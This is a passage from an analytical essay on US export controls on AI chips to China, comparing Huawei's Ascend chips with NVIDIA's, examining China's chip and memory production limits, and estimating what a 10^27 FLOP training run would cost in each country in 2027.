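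"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 210 B300s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half a percent of the compute used to train Grok 4, so any rented cluster fit for a frontier run is far above the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one towards the limit. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at many separate sites, which would be enough for experiments but not for one large training run.

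The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the chips originally went there for another purpose. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

It's hard to say yet how much this will change. The Bureau will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban, and the approvals for the H200 show how much its policy can change within a year. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. ByteDance, for one, needs many chips for these systems, and the same chips can train language models, so limiting the exemption to recommender systems will depend on how well someone checks what the chips are used for. Morrison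 Foerster also calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

If the Bureau refuses most licences, 2027 will look more like Scharre's scenario than any year since 2022 has. Chinese developers will no longer be able to legally rent large clusters of new chips. They will have to train on American chips already in China, whatever H200s both governments let through, smuggled chips, and chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies.

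## How fast are China's own AI chips improving?

Huawei, the telecommunications company that also designs China's leading AI chips, has already surpassed the A100, the limit for Chinese chips in Scharre's projection. Its Ascend 910C has 2.4 times the A100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's B300 has eight times the A100's speed, so Huawei has fallen further behind NVIDIA even though its chips have improved a good deal.

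China's position depends on how many of these chips Huawei can make as well as on how good they are. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* (2026) that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power made in China.

### Chip against chip

The table compares Huawei's chips with NVIDIA's best chips from about the same time. Each gap is NVIDIA's number divided by Huawei's. The first three rows use specifications collected in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Most of the later numbers come from Huawei and from Epoch AI's report.

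| Year | Huawei / NVIDIA | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed gap | Memory speed (trillion bytes/s) | Memory gap | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ascend 910A / A100 | 256 / 312 (16-bit) | 1.2 | 1.3 / 1.5 | 1.2 | 310 / 400 |
| 2022 | Ascend 910B / H100 | 376 / 989 (16-bit) | 2.6 | 1.6 / 3.3 | 2.1 | 400 / 700 |
| 2024 | Ascend 910C / B200 | 752 / 2,250 (16-bit) | 3.0 | 3.2 / 8.0 | 2.5 | 700 / 1,000 |
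| 2026 | Ascend 950DT / B300 | 1,000 / 4,500 (8-bit) | 4.5 | 4.0 / 8.0 | 2.0 | – |
| 2027 (planned) | Ascend 960DT / Rubin | 4,000 / 35,000 (4-bit) | 8.8 | 9.6 / 22 | 2.3 | – |

The speed gap has grown in every row, though the change of number format makes the last two rows hard to compare with the others. Blablová and Rahman nevertheless wrote in 2025 that Chinese hardware was closing the gap, from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Their own specifications show that all of this catching up came with the Ascend 910A in 2019. It was twice as fast on paper as the V100, then NVIDIA's best chip, but NVIDIA has pulled away ever since.

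Huawei's chips have fallen further behind NVIDIA's in memory speed, though they have kept up better in memory than in arithmetic. From the V100 to the B300, NVIDIA's memory speed grew 31% a year, while Huawei's grew 20% a year from the 910A to the 910C. Memory is still the strongest evidence for those who think China is catching up. Blablová and Rahman found that the memory speed of Chinese chips, though not the leading ones, had grown about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips, and thought the two might be level within a generation. The next generation has now arrived, and Huawei's 950DT has half the memory speed of the B300 and less than a fifth of Rubin's.

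At full speed, Huawei's 910C uses about twice as much energy as Nvidia's B200 for the same calculation. It does about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 2.25 trillion for the B200.

McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the newest Ascend chip, the 950, would have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the older 910C, at about 8,000 compared with about 12,000. But the 950 adds hardware for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the 910C lacks. A developer who can train with 8-bit numbers therefore gets about a third more operations per second from the 950, while one who needs 16-bit numbers is better off with the 910C.

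Huawei's chips are also further behind NVIDIA's in practice than their peak speeds suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature. The 910C has 76% of the H100's peak speed, but researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that it performed about 60% as well. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to using NVIDIA chips.

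### The faster roadmap

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The Ascend 960 was due at the end of 2027, with 2,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and 4,000 trillion at 4 bits. The 970 would double both numbers a year later.

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the release of its 960 chips. The 960DT, meant for training and for generating output, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report on that year's conference. The 960PR, meant for processing users' prompts and for recommender systems, is due in the third quarter. The 970 and 980 follow in 2028 and 2029. *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the 960DT's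 memory speed as 9.6 trillion bytes per second, more than the doubling Xu had promised. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed will be double what people expected. If they expected the 4,000 trillion operations per second in Xu's speech, it will be about 8,000 trillion.

These are all company claims about chips that nobody outside Huawei has tested. Huawei's record on the 950 is decent so far. The first version went on sale on schedule in March 2026, in a card called the Atlas 350. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports Huawei's figure of 1,560 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits for the card. That is about a fifth less than Xu had announced for the chip, though Huawei also lists faster versions. Huawei claims the card is 2.8 times as fast as NVIDIA's H20, which is only slightly above the 2.6 ratio of their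 TPP scores.

The new dates weaken the best-known forecasts of a widening gap. McGuire expected NVIDIA's best chip to be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI puts the gap at 17.5 times next year, dividing Rubin's 35,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits by the Ascend 950's 2,000 trillion. Huawei's own publicity implies nearly the same ratio. Xu said that a Huawei system of 8,192 Ascend 950s would have 6.7 times the computing power of NVIDIA's coming Rubin system. The NVIDIA system has 72 Rubin chips, so Huawei needs about 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the power, which makes each Rubin worth about 17 Ascends.

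Both forecasts, though, assumed that the 960 would arrive at the end of 2027. If the 960DT arrives in early 2027 at the speed in Xu's speech, Rubin will be a little under nine times as fast. If the 960PR then reaches 8,000 trillion operations per second, Rubin will be about four and a half times as fast. That last figure needs caution because it applies only to 4-bit numbers, which are more useful for running models than for training them. At 8 bits, the 960 in Xu's speech would only match the H100 of 2022. Somala and Bye (2026) wrote *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* a week after Huawei's announcement. They took the new roadmap into account and still expected Huawei to be around four years behind until 2030.

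### What limits production

A chip factory prints circuits with light, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Practically all of them come from one Dutch company, ASML, which can't sell them to China. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, has to use older machines that use 193-nanometre light. SMIC gets finer lines by printing one layer in several passes, each with a different part of the pattern. Every pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment.

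SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only 20%. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030, since Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready before then. So most of the speedup that Huawei promises for the next two generations has to come from putting more silicon into each package and redesigning the chip to use lower-precision numbers.

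Using more silicon is expensive when many of the chips made from it don't work. A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work, and Blablová and Rahman cite yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% for TSMC's. Yield falls quickly as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory with a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would get 12% on an 800-square-millimetre AI chip.

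The same arithmetic probably explains why the 950 is a step backwards. The 910C consists of two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 of two pieces of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger pieces would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Huawei could use the larger pieces in the 910C partly because it hadn't depended on SMIC for them. By McGuire's count, TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, for buyers who concealed that they were acting for Huawei. TSMC says it followed the rules.

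The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips more than the supply of silicon does. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of pieces of silicon a year. But Chinese factories made hardly any HBM before 2026, so Huawei has relied on a stockpile. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the American ban took effect. That is enough for one to two million Ascends, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

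CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to ease the HBM shortage. In Epoch AI's model, it increases the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, but Huawei will have to compete with other Chinese chip designers for the memory. In the meantime, to get around the shortage, Huawei has designed the 950PR, the version in the Atlas 350, to use a slower memory. Xu described it as a low-cost HBM, while Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones. It delivers 1.6 trillion bytes per second, half as much as the 910C's memory. Huawei saves its faster HBM for the 950DT, which needs it for training.

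### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them so closely that they work as a single machine, which it calls a SuperPoD. The first, CloudMatrix 384, links 384 of the 910C chips. Huawei gives its peak speed as 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's comparable product joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, and 72 B200s have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The stated peak of Huawei's machine is therefore 1.85 times as high, but it uses 5.3 times as many chips.

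The 384 Ascend chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 would draw 269 kilowatts at their rated power. The whole system draws about 559 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as NVIDIA's, and uses about twice as much energy per operation. Much of the difference comes from its optical links, which it needs because copper cables can't carry fast signals across sixteen racks. In September 2026 Huawei announced new optical parts for its 960 SuperPoD that it says will save more than 550 kilowatts compared with 48,000 conventional modules, or about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses.

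China can probably manage with chips that use twice as much energy for the same computation, which is a much smaller problem than a shortage of chips. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, and McGuire counts power generation among the fields in which China equals or surpasses the United States.

Communication is harder to judge. In the CloudMatrix 384, as in NVIDIA's rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned for late 2026 with up to 8,192 chips, is too large for that. According to Epoch AI, its network joins 64 chips in a rack, sixteen racks in a group and eight groups in the whole machine, and data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this slows training. Xu said the new SuperPoD would have about 27 times the peak speed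 of the old one but train models only 17 times as fast. Its total memory speed is also about 27 times as high, so slow memory can't explain the difference, but congestion might.

Customers are buying the smaller machines. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip SuperPoDs by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). (董 credits the 1,000 to the 950, which is hard to believe, since the 950DT wasn't due until the end of the year.) It is less clear how many customers use them for training. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, now claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The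 DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. If Meituan's claim is true, large training runs on Chinese hardware are now possible, whatever they cost.

### How much computing power does Huawei make?

Forecasters estimate total computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each. McGuire did this for two cases. In the high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and its total computing power is 5%, 4% and 2% of NVIDIA's in those years. McGuire called the assumptions behind these percentages very aggressive, though they are often quoted as the forecast. In the middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share is under 3% in 2025 and falls to 1% by 2027. For both cases, McGuire assumed that NVIDIA would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 50% more in each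 of the next two years, and that Huawei would still be making only the 950 in 2027.

Later estimates of chip output are close to the high case. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, the number McGuire considered aggressive, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million. A year earlier, Huawei had planned for up to 1.6 million pieces of silicon in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two pieces per chip, that is enough for about 800,000 chips.

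Even so, Huawei's share of computing power has hardly moved. Epoch AI converts each company's 2026 output into the equivalent number of H100s and gets 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for NVIDIA. NVIDIA's total is roughly 25 times Huawei's, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of NVIDIA, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. NVIDIA makes about four times as many chips (5.9 million), and its chips are nearly seven times as fast. The comparison leaves out software and networks, which would probably both widen the gap.

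Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips is more worrying for Huawei than the total:

| Chips | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only the 240,000 in the third row have Chinese HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are guesses based on the revenue of two distributors. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would be about 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. It would make just under a million H100-equivalents that year, barely more than it makes with HBM from all sources in 2026. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories would cost over $40 billion and raise its 2028 output to only 11% of NVIDIA's.

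By 2028, memory will be less of a problem and chip speed a bigger one. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its computing power per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7 to nine times Huawei's. Epoch's model predates Huawei's faster roadmap, so the ninefold figure may be too high, but a better Ascend 960 wouldn't increase the supply of HBM.

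Huawei's output for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would still be more than enough for a frontier training run if one developer had all of it. At 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, six times the compute used to train Grok 4. But the chips are spread over many companies, which need most of them to serve their users.

### Do export controls speed up China's chip industry?

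Some observers think American export controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards methods that need less computing power. The website Geopolitechs argues that once Chinese customers have moved to local suppliers and programmers have got used to local software, NVIDIA could be shut out of the market even if Washington lifted the controls.

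The argument about customers is convincing. NVIDIA had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and its chief executive put the share at 50% in May 2025. Huawei now says that Ascend outsells NVIDIA in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is easy to believe because NVIDIA sells almost nothing there. Customers also help improve a chipmaker's software. NVIDIA's got good partly because leading AI developers kept finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei's.

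But Huawei isn't short of customers. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip has sold out there and that domestic chips still can't fully replace the H200. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips around the world because it couldn't meet demand at home. More demand can't quickly lead to more chips, because HBM and lithography machines are in short supply and other American and allied controls restrict both. The argument about substitution is therefore much stronger against the ban on selling finished chips, which sends customers to Huawei, than against the limits on equipment and memory.

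Timing matters too, because revenue from those customers pays for research that takes years to show results. Huawei hopes to get around its lack of EUV machines mainly by stacking layers of circuits. It started with a phone chip in 2026 and reports that stacking fits 54% more transistors into the same area, but it doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. NVIDIA expects to stack denser layers in 2028. China can still buy most of the equipment for bonding the layers, and it seems to be buying a lot. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

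It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government had already named hardware as a weakness, and Huawei released its first large AI chip in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips. The people who argue about it also have interests or policies to defend. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, who says that China is "right behind us", wants permission to sell there, and McGuire's estimates are part of a case for keeping the controls. The evidence favours McGuire on production in 2027, but it remains plausible that the controls will produce a stronger Chinese industry over a decade.

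### Frozen, lagging or improving slowly?

Huawei's chips have improved more slowly than NVIDIA's since 2019. From the 910A to the 910C, Huawei's 16-bit speed rose 2.9-fold in five years, doubling every 3.2 years. NVIDIA's doubled every 1.7 years from the A100 to the B300. At those rates, the gap between them doubles about every three and a half years, which is close to what happened between 2020 and 2026.

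Epoch AI predicts a roughly constant lag of three to four years for the rest of the decade. On Huawei's old roadmap, the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200 of late 2024 would have been the 970, in late 2028. A constant lag is compatible with a 17.5-fold gap next year because the ratio jumps whenever the leader releases a new generation, and NVIDIA's 4-bit speed rises 2.6-fold from the B300 to Rubin in little more than a year. If the 960PR reaches B200 speeds at 4 bits in the third quarter of 2027, the lag in that format will be under three years, shorter than Epoch AI expected.

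The gap is smaller per dollar, and the cost multiple depends on performance per dollar. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the 910B and the H100 offered equal speed per dollar in 2022, although they used an H100 price of $44,000. At the $30,000 that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the H100 offered 1.5 times as much speed per dollar. The B200 offered 2.2 times as much as the 910C. For 2026, Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, so the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much speed per dollar at 4 bits but only about 2.3 times as much at 8 bits. For training, then, NVIDIA's advantage per dollar grew until 2024 and then stayed about the same, though Rubin may well widen it again.

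These numbers all contradict Scharre's assumption that China's hardware does not improve. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, even the 910C offers more than twice as much 16-bit speed per dollar as the A100 did. But the 910C is sold out and most of the 950s are built for running models, so many Chinese developers in 2026 are still training on whatever NVIDIA chips they already own. For them, the assumption is roughly right.

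## What would the same training run cost in each country in 2027?

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would cost an American developer around $250 million on NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or $130 million on the newer Rubins. A Chinese developer that had to buy chips would pay between about $430 million and $1.9 billion, depending on which ones it could get. One that rented new chips abroad would pay the same as any other renter, but the American rule of November 2026 makes renting abroad much harder. These figures are rough, and chip prices in China have moved so fast in 2026 that some may be out of date before a run starts.

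### The formula and its inputs

The calculation covers hardware and electricity for the final run only. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

chip-hours = 10^27 ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × (hardware cost per chip ÷ hours of life + power × electricity price)

In the United States, a rack of 72 GB300s costs the largest cloud companies about $4 million and a rack of 72 Rubins $7.8 million, according to Morgan Stanley estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. That is $55,600 per GB300 and $108,300 per Rubin, including each chip's share of the server. Small buyers pay more. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), based on recent purchase orders, puts a GB300 rack at just under $5.0 million, or $5.7 million installed. The calculation adds the difference between those two figures, about $10,000 per chip, to both American per-chip prices to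 cover networking and installation.

Servers and networking cost less per chip for older and Chinese chips. xAI's Colossus, which has 200,000 H100s and H200s, cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI prices the chip alone at $26,000 to $30,000, which leaves $5,000 to $9,000 for everything else. The calculation rounds this up to $10,000, split evenly between the server and the network.

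The Chinese prices come from scattered reports:

- **A100:** Servers in China had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. With the usual eight chips, that is about $10,000 per chip, server included.
- **H20:** IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) uses a price of $11,500.
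- **H200:** The American price of $26,000 would rise to $34,700 if NVIDIA passed on the whole of Washington's 25% fee. But a Chinese university agreed in October 2026 to pay 437,350 yuan each for two cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is $62,500.
- **Huawei's Ascend 950DT:** Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000.
- **B300:** A server cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, in China in April 2026, compared with $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026). By November the black-market price was $2.8 million, as Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports. Downing calls the machine a rack, but a full rack of 72 costs more than that in America, so this is presumably an eight-chip server.

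In the calculation, chips last 40,000 hours, which is five years with about a tenth of the time idle. The A100s last half as long because they are already five years old. Electricity costs 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in each country, which was the American industrial average in June 2026. Power per chip, including the server, ranges from 0.8 kilowatts for an A100 to 3.5 for a Rubin. Huawei's chips use 1.5 kilowatts, as in the CloudMatrix 384. The figure for the H20, 1.0 kilowatts, is an assumption.

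The calculation uses a utilisation of 40% for all chips except Huawei's. Theirs is 30%, because in DeepSeek's tests they were further behind NVIDIA's than their peak speeds suggest. All the chips use 8-bit numbers except the A100, which has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and has to use 16-bit numbers.

A GB300 running at 40% of its 8-bit speed does 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run takes 139 million chip-hours. Each chip-hour costs $1.64 for hardware and $0.17 for electricity, so the run costs $252 million.

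Rubin's speed is harder to establish than its price. The calculation uses 17,500 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, half of the chip's 4-bit speed. That is 3.5 times the GB300's speed, which roughly fits NVIDIA's claim that Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says only that Rubin's tensor cores have twice Blackwell's throughput. If the whole chip were only twice as fast as Blackwell, the run would cost about $230 million, and Rubin would save little over the GB300.

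### The results

| Chips | Cost of the run | Multiple against GB300 | Multiple against Rubin | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, American buyer | $130 million | 0.5 | 1 | 17,000 |
| GB300, American buyer | $252 million | 1 | 1.9 | 58,000 |
| H200, American price plus fee | $433 million | 1.7 | 3.3 | 146,000 |
| B300 bought in China, April price | $548 million | 2.2 | 4.2 | 64,000 |
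| H200, Chinese price | $677 million | 2.7 | 5.2 | 146,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $822 million | 3.3 | 6.3 | 386,000 |
| B300 bought in China, November price | $1.4 billion | 5.6 | 11 | 64,000 |
| H20 | $1.5 billion | 5.9 | 11 | 980,000 |
| Used A100 | $1.9 billion | 7.4 | 14 | 930,000 |

The table leaves out renting because rent also covers the owner's profit and building. At the median American cloud rent that IFP found in late 2025, $5.16 per B300 per hour, the run would cost about $800 million. A Chinese developer renting at that price would pay the same as an American developer without its own chips. Chinese developers may already have been renting this way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and cites an export lawyer who thinks this may have happened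 in data centres abroad.

The dollar amounts are probably too low for both countries. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning a GB300 at $2.36 an hour, compared with $1.81 here. Most of the difference is the cost of data-centre space, which would be about 50 cents an hour for a GB300 at the American rate that Data Gravity cites. Judging by the cost of Grok 4, 10^27 FLOP on H100s would also cost nearly $1 billion, much more than the formula gives for H200s at any price in the table. The multiples should be more reliable, since some of these errors affect both countries.

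Three Chinese cases exceed Scharre's factor of ten when compared with Rubins, but none reaches it when compared with GB300s. The closest match to Scharre's projection would be a developer who could still buy new A100s at their 2023 price, about $13,000 in 2025 dollars based on Epoch AI's figures. That developer's run would cost $1.4 billion, 11 times as much as a run on Rubins. But half of this gap arises because the A100s use 16-bit arithmetic while the Rubins use 8-bit. If both sides trained at 16 bits, the multiple would be 5.6. It would be about the same if the American developer trained at 8 bits on GB300s. That comparison is probably the better guide for runs that start in early 2027, because leading developers have rarely trained on newly released chips.

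### Which inputs matter most?

Each row below changes one input and gives the new multiple against GB300s.

| Change | Chips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays the American price of $26,000, with no fee | H200, Chinese price | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Server price goes from $1 million to $2.8 million | B300 bought in China | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Utilisation falls from 30% to 20% | Ascend 950DT | 3.3 | 4.9 |
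| Both sides train with 16-bit numbers | Used A100 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| The American developer trains with 4-bit numbers | H200, Chinese price | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Chips last 40,000 more hours instead of 20,000 | Used A100 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| The American buyer pays $5 million per rack | H200, Chinese price | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Chinese electricity costs 5 cents instead of 9.2 | Ascend 950DT | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Electricity makes the least difference, even for Huawei's machines, which use a lot of power. Data Gravity assumes that a very large buyer in a cheap American market pays five cents per kilowatt-hour. If the Chinese developer paid nothing for power, the Huawei multiple would still be 2.8.

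The number format could matter more than anything else, though perhaps not by 2027. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that nobody was yet using Blackwell's extra speed at 4 bits to train large models. OpenAI had used a 4-bit format for one model, but mixed it with longer numbers, so the calculations still ran on the 8-bit circuits. Google and Anthropic rely largely on chips that can't train with 4-bit numbers. If someone gets 4-bit training to work at full scale, a developer with H200s, which can't do 4-bit arithmetic, will fall much further behind even if the chips on sale stay the same.

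### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in December 2025 that a Chinese developer using H200s would pay roughly 1.5 times as much as an American developer using B300s for a training cluster with the same computing power. This is well below most of the multiples above, mainly because IFP assumes the Chinese buyer pays normal prices.

An eight-chip B300 server performs 36,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and an eight-chip H200 server 16,000 trillion, so the Chinese cluster, which uses H200s, needs 2.25 times as many servers. IFP estimates relative server prices from rents, which are $22.58 an hour for an H200 server and $41.24 for a B300 server. The Chinese developer therefore spends 1.23 times as much on servers. It also spends 2.25 times as much on the network, because IFP assumes that each chip costs the same to connect, and 1.52 times as much on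 energy.

IFP then weights these by their share of the cost of an American cluster: 71% for servers, 19% for the network and 10% for energy. It takes these shares from 41 clusters in Epoch AI's data. The result is 1.45, or slightly more if the larger cluster needs an extra layer of switches. The formula in this section gives nearly the same result, 1.4, for H200s at the American price.

The network's share of the cost also explains why IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) put the premium at 20% for the B30A, a chip with half the B300's speed at half its price, which Washington decided not to allow for export. For the same computing power, a buyer would spend as much on B30As as on B300s but would have twice as many chips to connect. The network is 19% of the total cost, so doubling it adds 19%.

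IFP's 50% figure leaves out the 25% fee, the scarcity of H200s in China and any difference in utilisation. IFP allows for Chinese subsidies elsewhere in its analysis, but a subsidy only moves the cost from the developer to the government. If American developers can use 4-bit arithmetic, IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would offer only a fifth as much performance per dollar as theirs.

For older chips, the same method gives a cost multiple of about six for A100s if an eight-chip server runs at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. IFP lists 5,000 trillion, which would halve the multiple, but that figure seems to include skipped operations. The multiple is ten only for the 2017 V100, the one chip in IFP's comparison that needs no export licence.

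### More chips, more power, more failures

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests that matching a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. This estimate is based only on the chips' peak speeds with 16-bit numbers. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, either cluster would do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, a little less than the run in this section.

At IFP's server ratings, the 100,000 B200s would draw about 180 megawatts. The 300,000 Huawei chips would draw about 440 megawatts if they used as much power as they do in the CloudMatrix 384. At the American price, the extra electricity would cost $57 million for 100 days, or about $1 billion over five years. At Blablová and Rahman's prices, the Huawei chips would cost about $7.8 billion and the B200s $3.5 billion, so the extra spending on chips would still be several times the extra spending on electricity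 over five years. But a developer would also need to find a site with another 260 megawatts, which in many places would take years.

With three times as many chips, the Chinese cluster would also have about three times as many failures. At the 9% annual rate Meta found, about 25 chips a day would fail in the American cluster and 74 in the Chinese one. The chips in a training run work in sync, so one failure can stop all of them until the developer restarts from a saved copy. IFP describes Huawei's chips as less reliable, so their failure rate may well be higher.

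RAND assumes in its ratio that both clusters achieve the same utilisation. If the Chinese cluster achieved 30% and the American one 40%, the Chinese cluster would need 400,000 chips. If the American developer also switched to 8-bit numbers, which the 910C can't use for this kind of arithmetic, the Chinese cluster would need about 800,000.

### When there aren't enough chips to buy

In China, buyers willing to pay the cost multiple often still cannot get the computation. The university's price of $62,500 was for two H200s, and nobody knows what 146,000 would cost, because no buyer there could get that many.

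A developer with about 10,000 H200s, the number that ByteDance and Tencent each received, would need four years to finish the run. Each company may buy up to 100,000 but must keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to EconoTimes, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November, enough for four such runs at once. Beijing hasn't let them in in large numbers, and Technopolis News reports that NVIDIA's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, has since said the company will stop selling H200s to China.

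The other chips would also be hard to get in these numbers. The run would need more Ascend 950DTs than the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, or two-thirds of the 1.46 million H20s that IFP estimates NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. Owners bought many of those H20s to run models for users. A rented cluster of 64,000 B300s would be about 300 times the size at which the new American rule requires a licence.

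With supply this limited, even a government subsidy would mainly raise prices. Buyers in China have bid up the price of old A100s and are using gaming cards for AI. Being able to pay a high price doesn't always help, because many buyers also avoid keeping NVIDIA hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions, according to industry sources quoted in The Standard.

The new rule has meanwhile led sellers to offer thousands of B300s that were meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Data centres in Asia are looking for American customers, and the rents they charge have dipped. B300 servers are still for sale on China's grey market, but at the November black-market price one costs about five times as much as in the United States.

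Americans also face shortages, though milder ones. H200 rents rose 143% and B200 rents 111% between the start of 2026 and October, according to figures from the investment firm a16z in 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026). An American developer that has to rent at these prices pays far more than the $252 million in the table. For a small run, a Chinese company that bought its chips years ago may pay less than its American rival.

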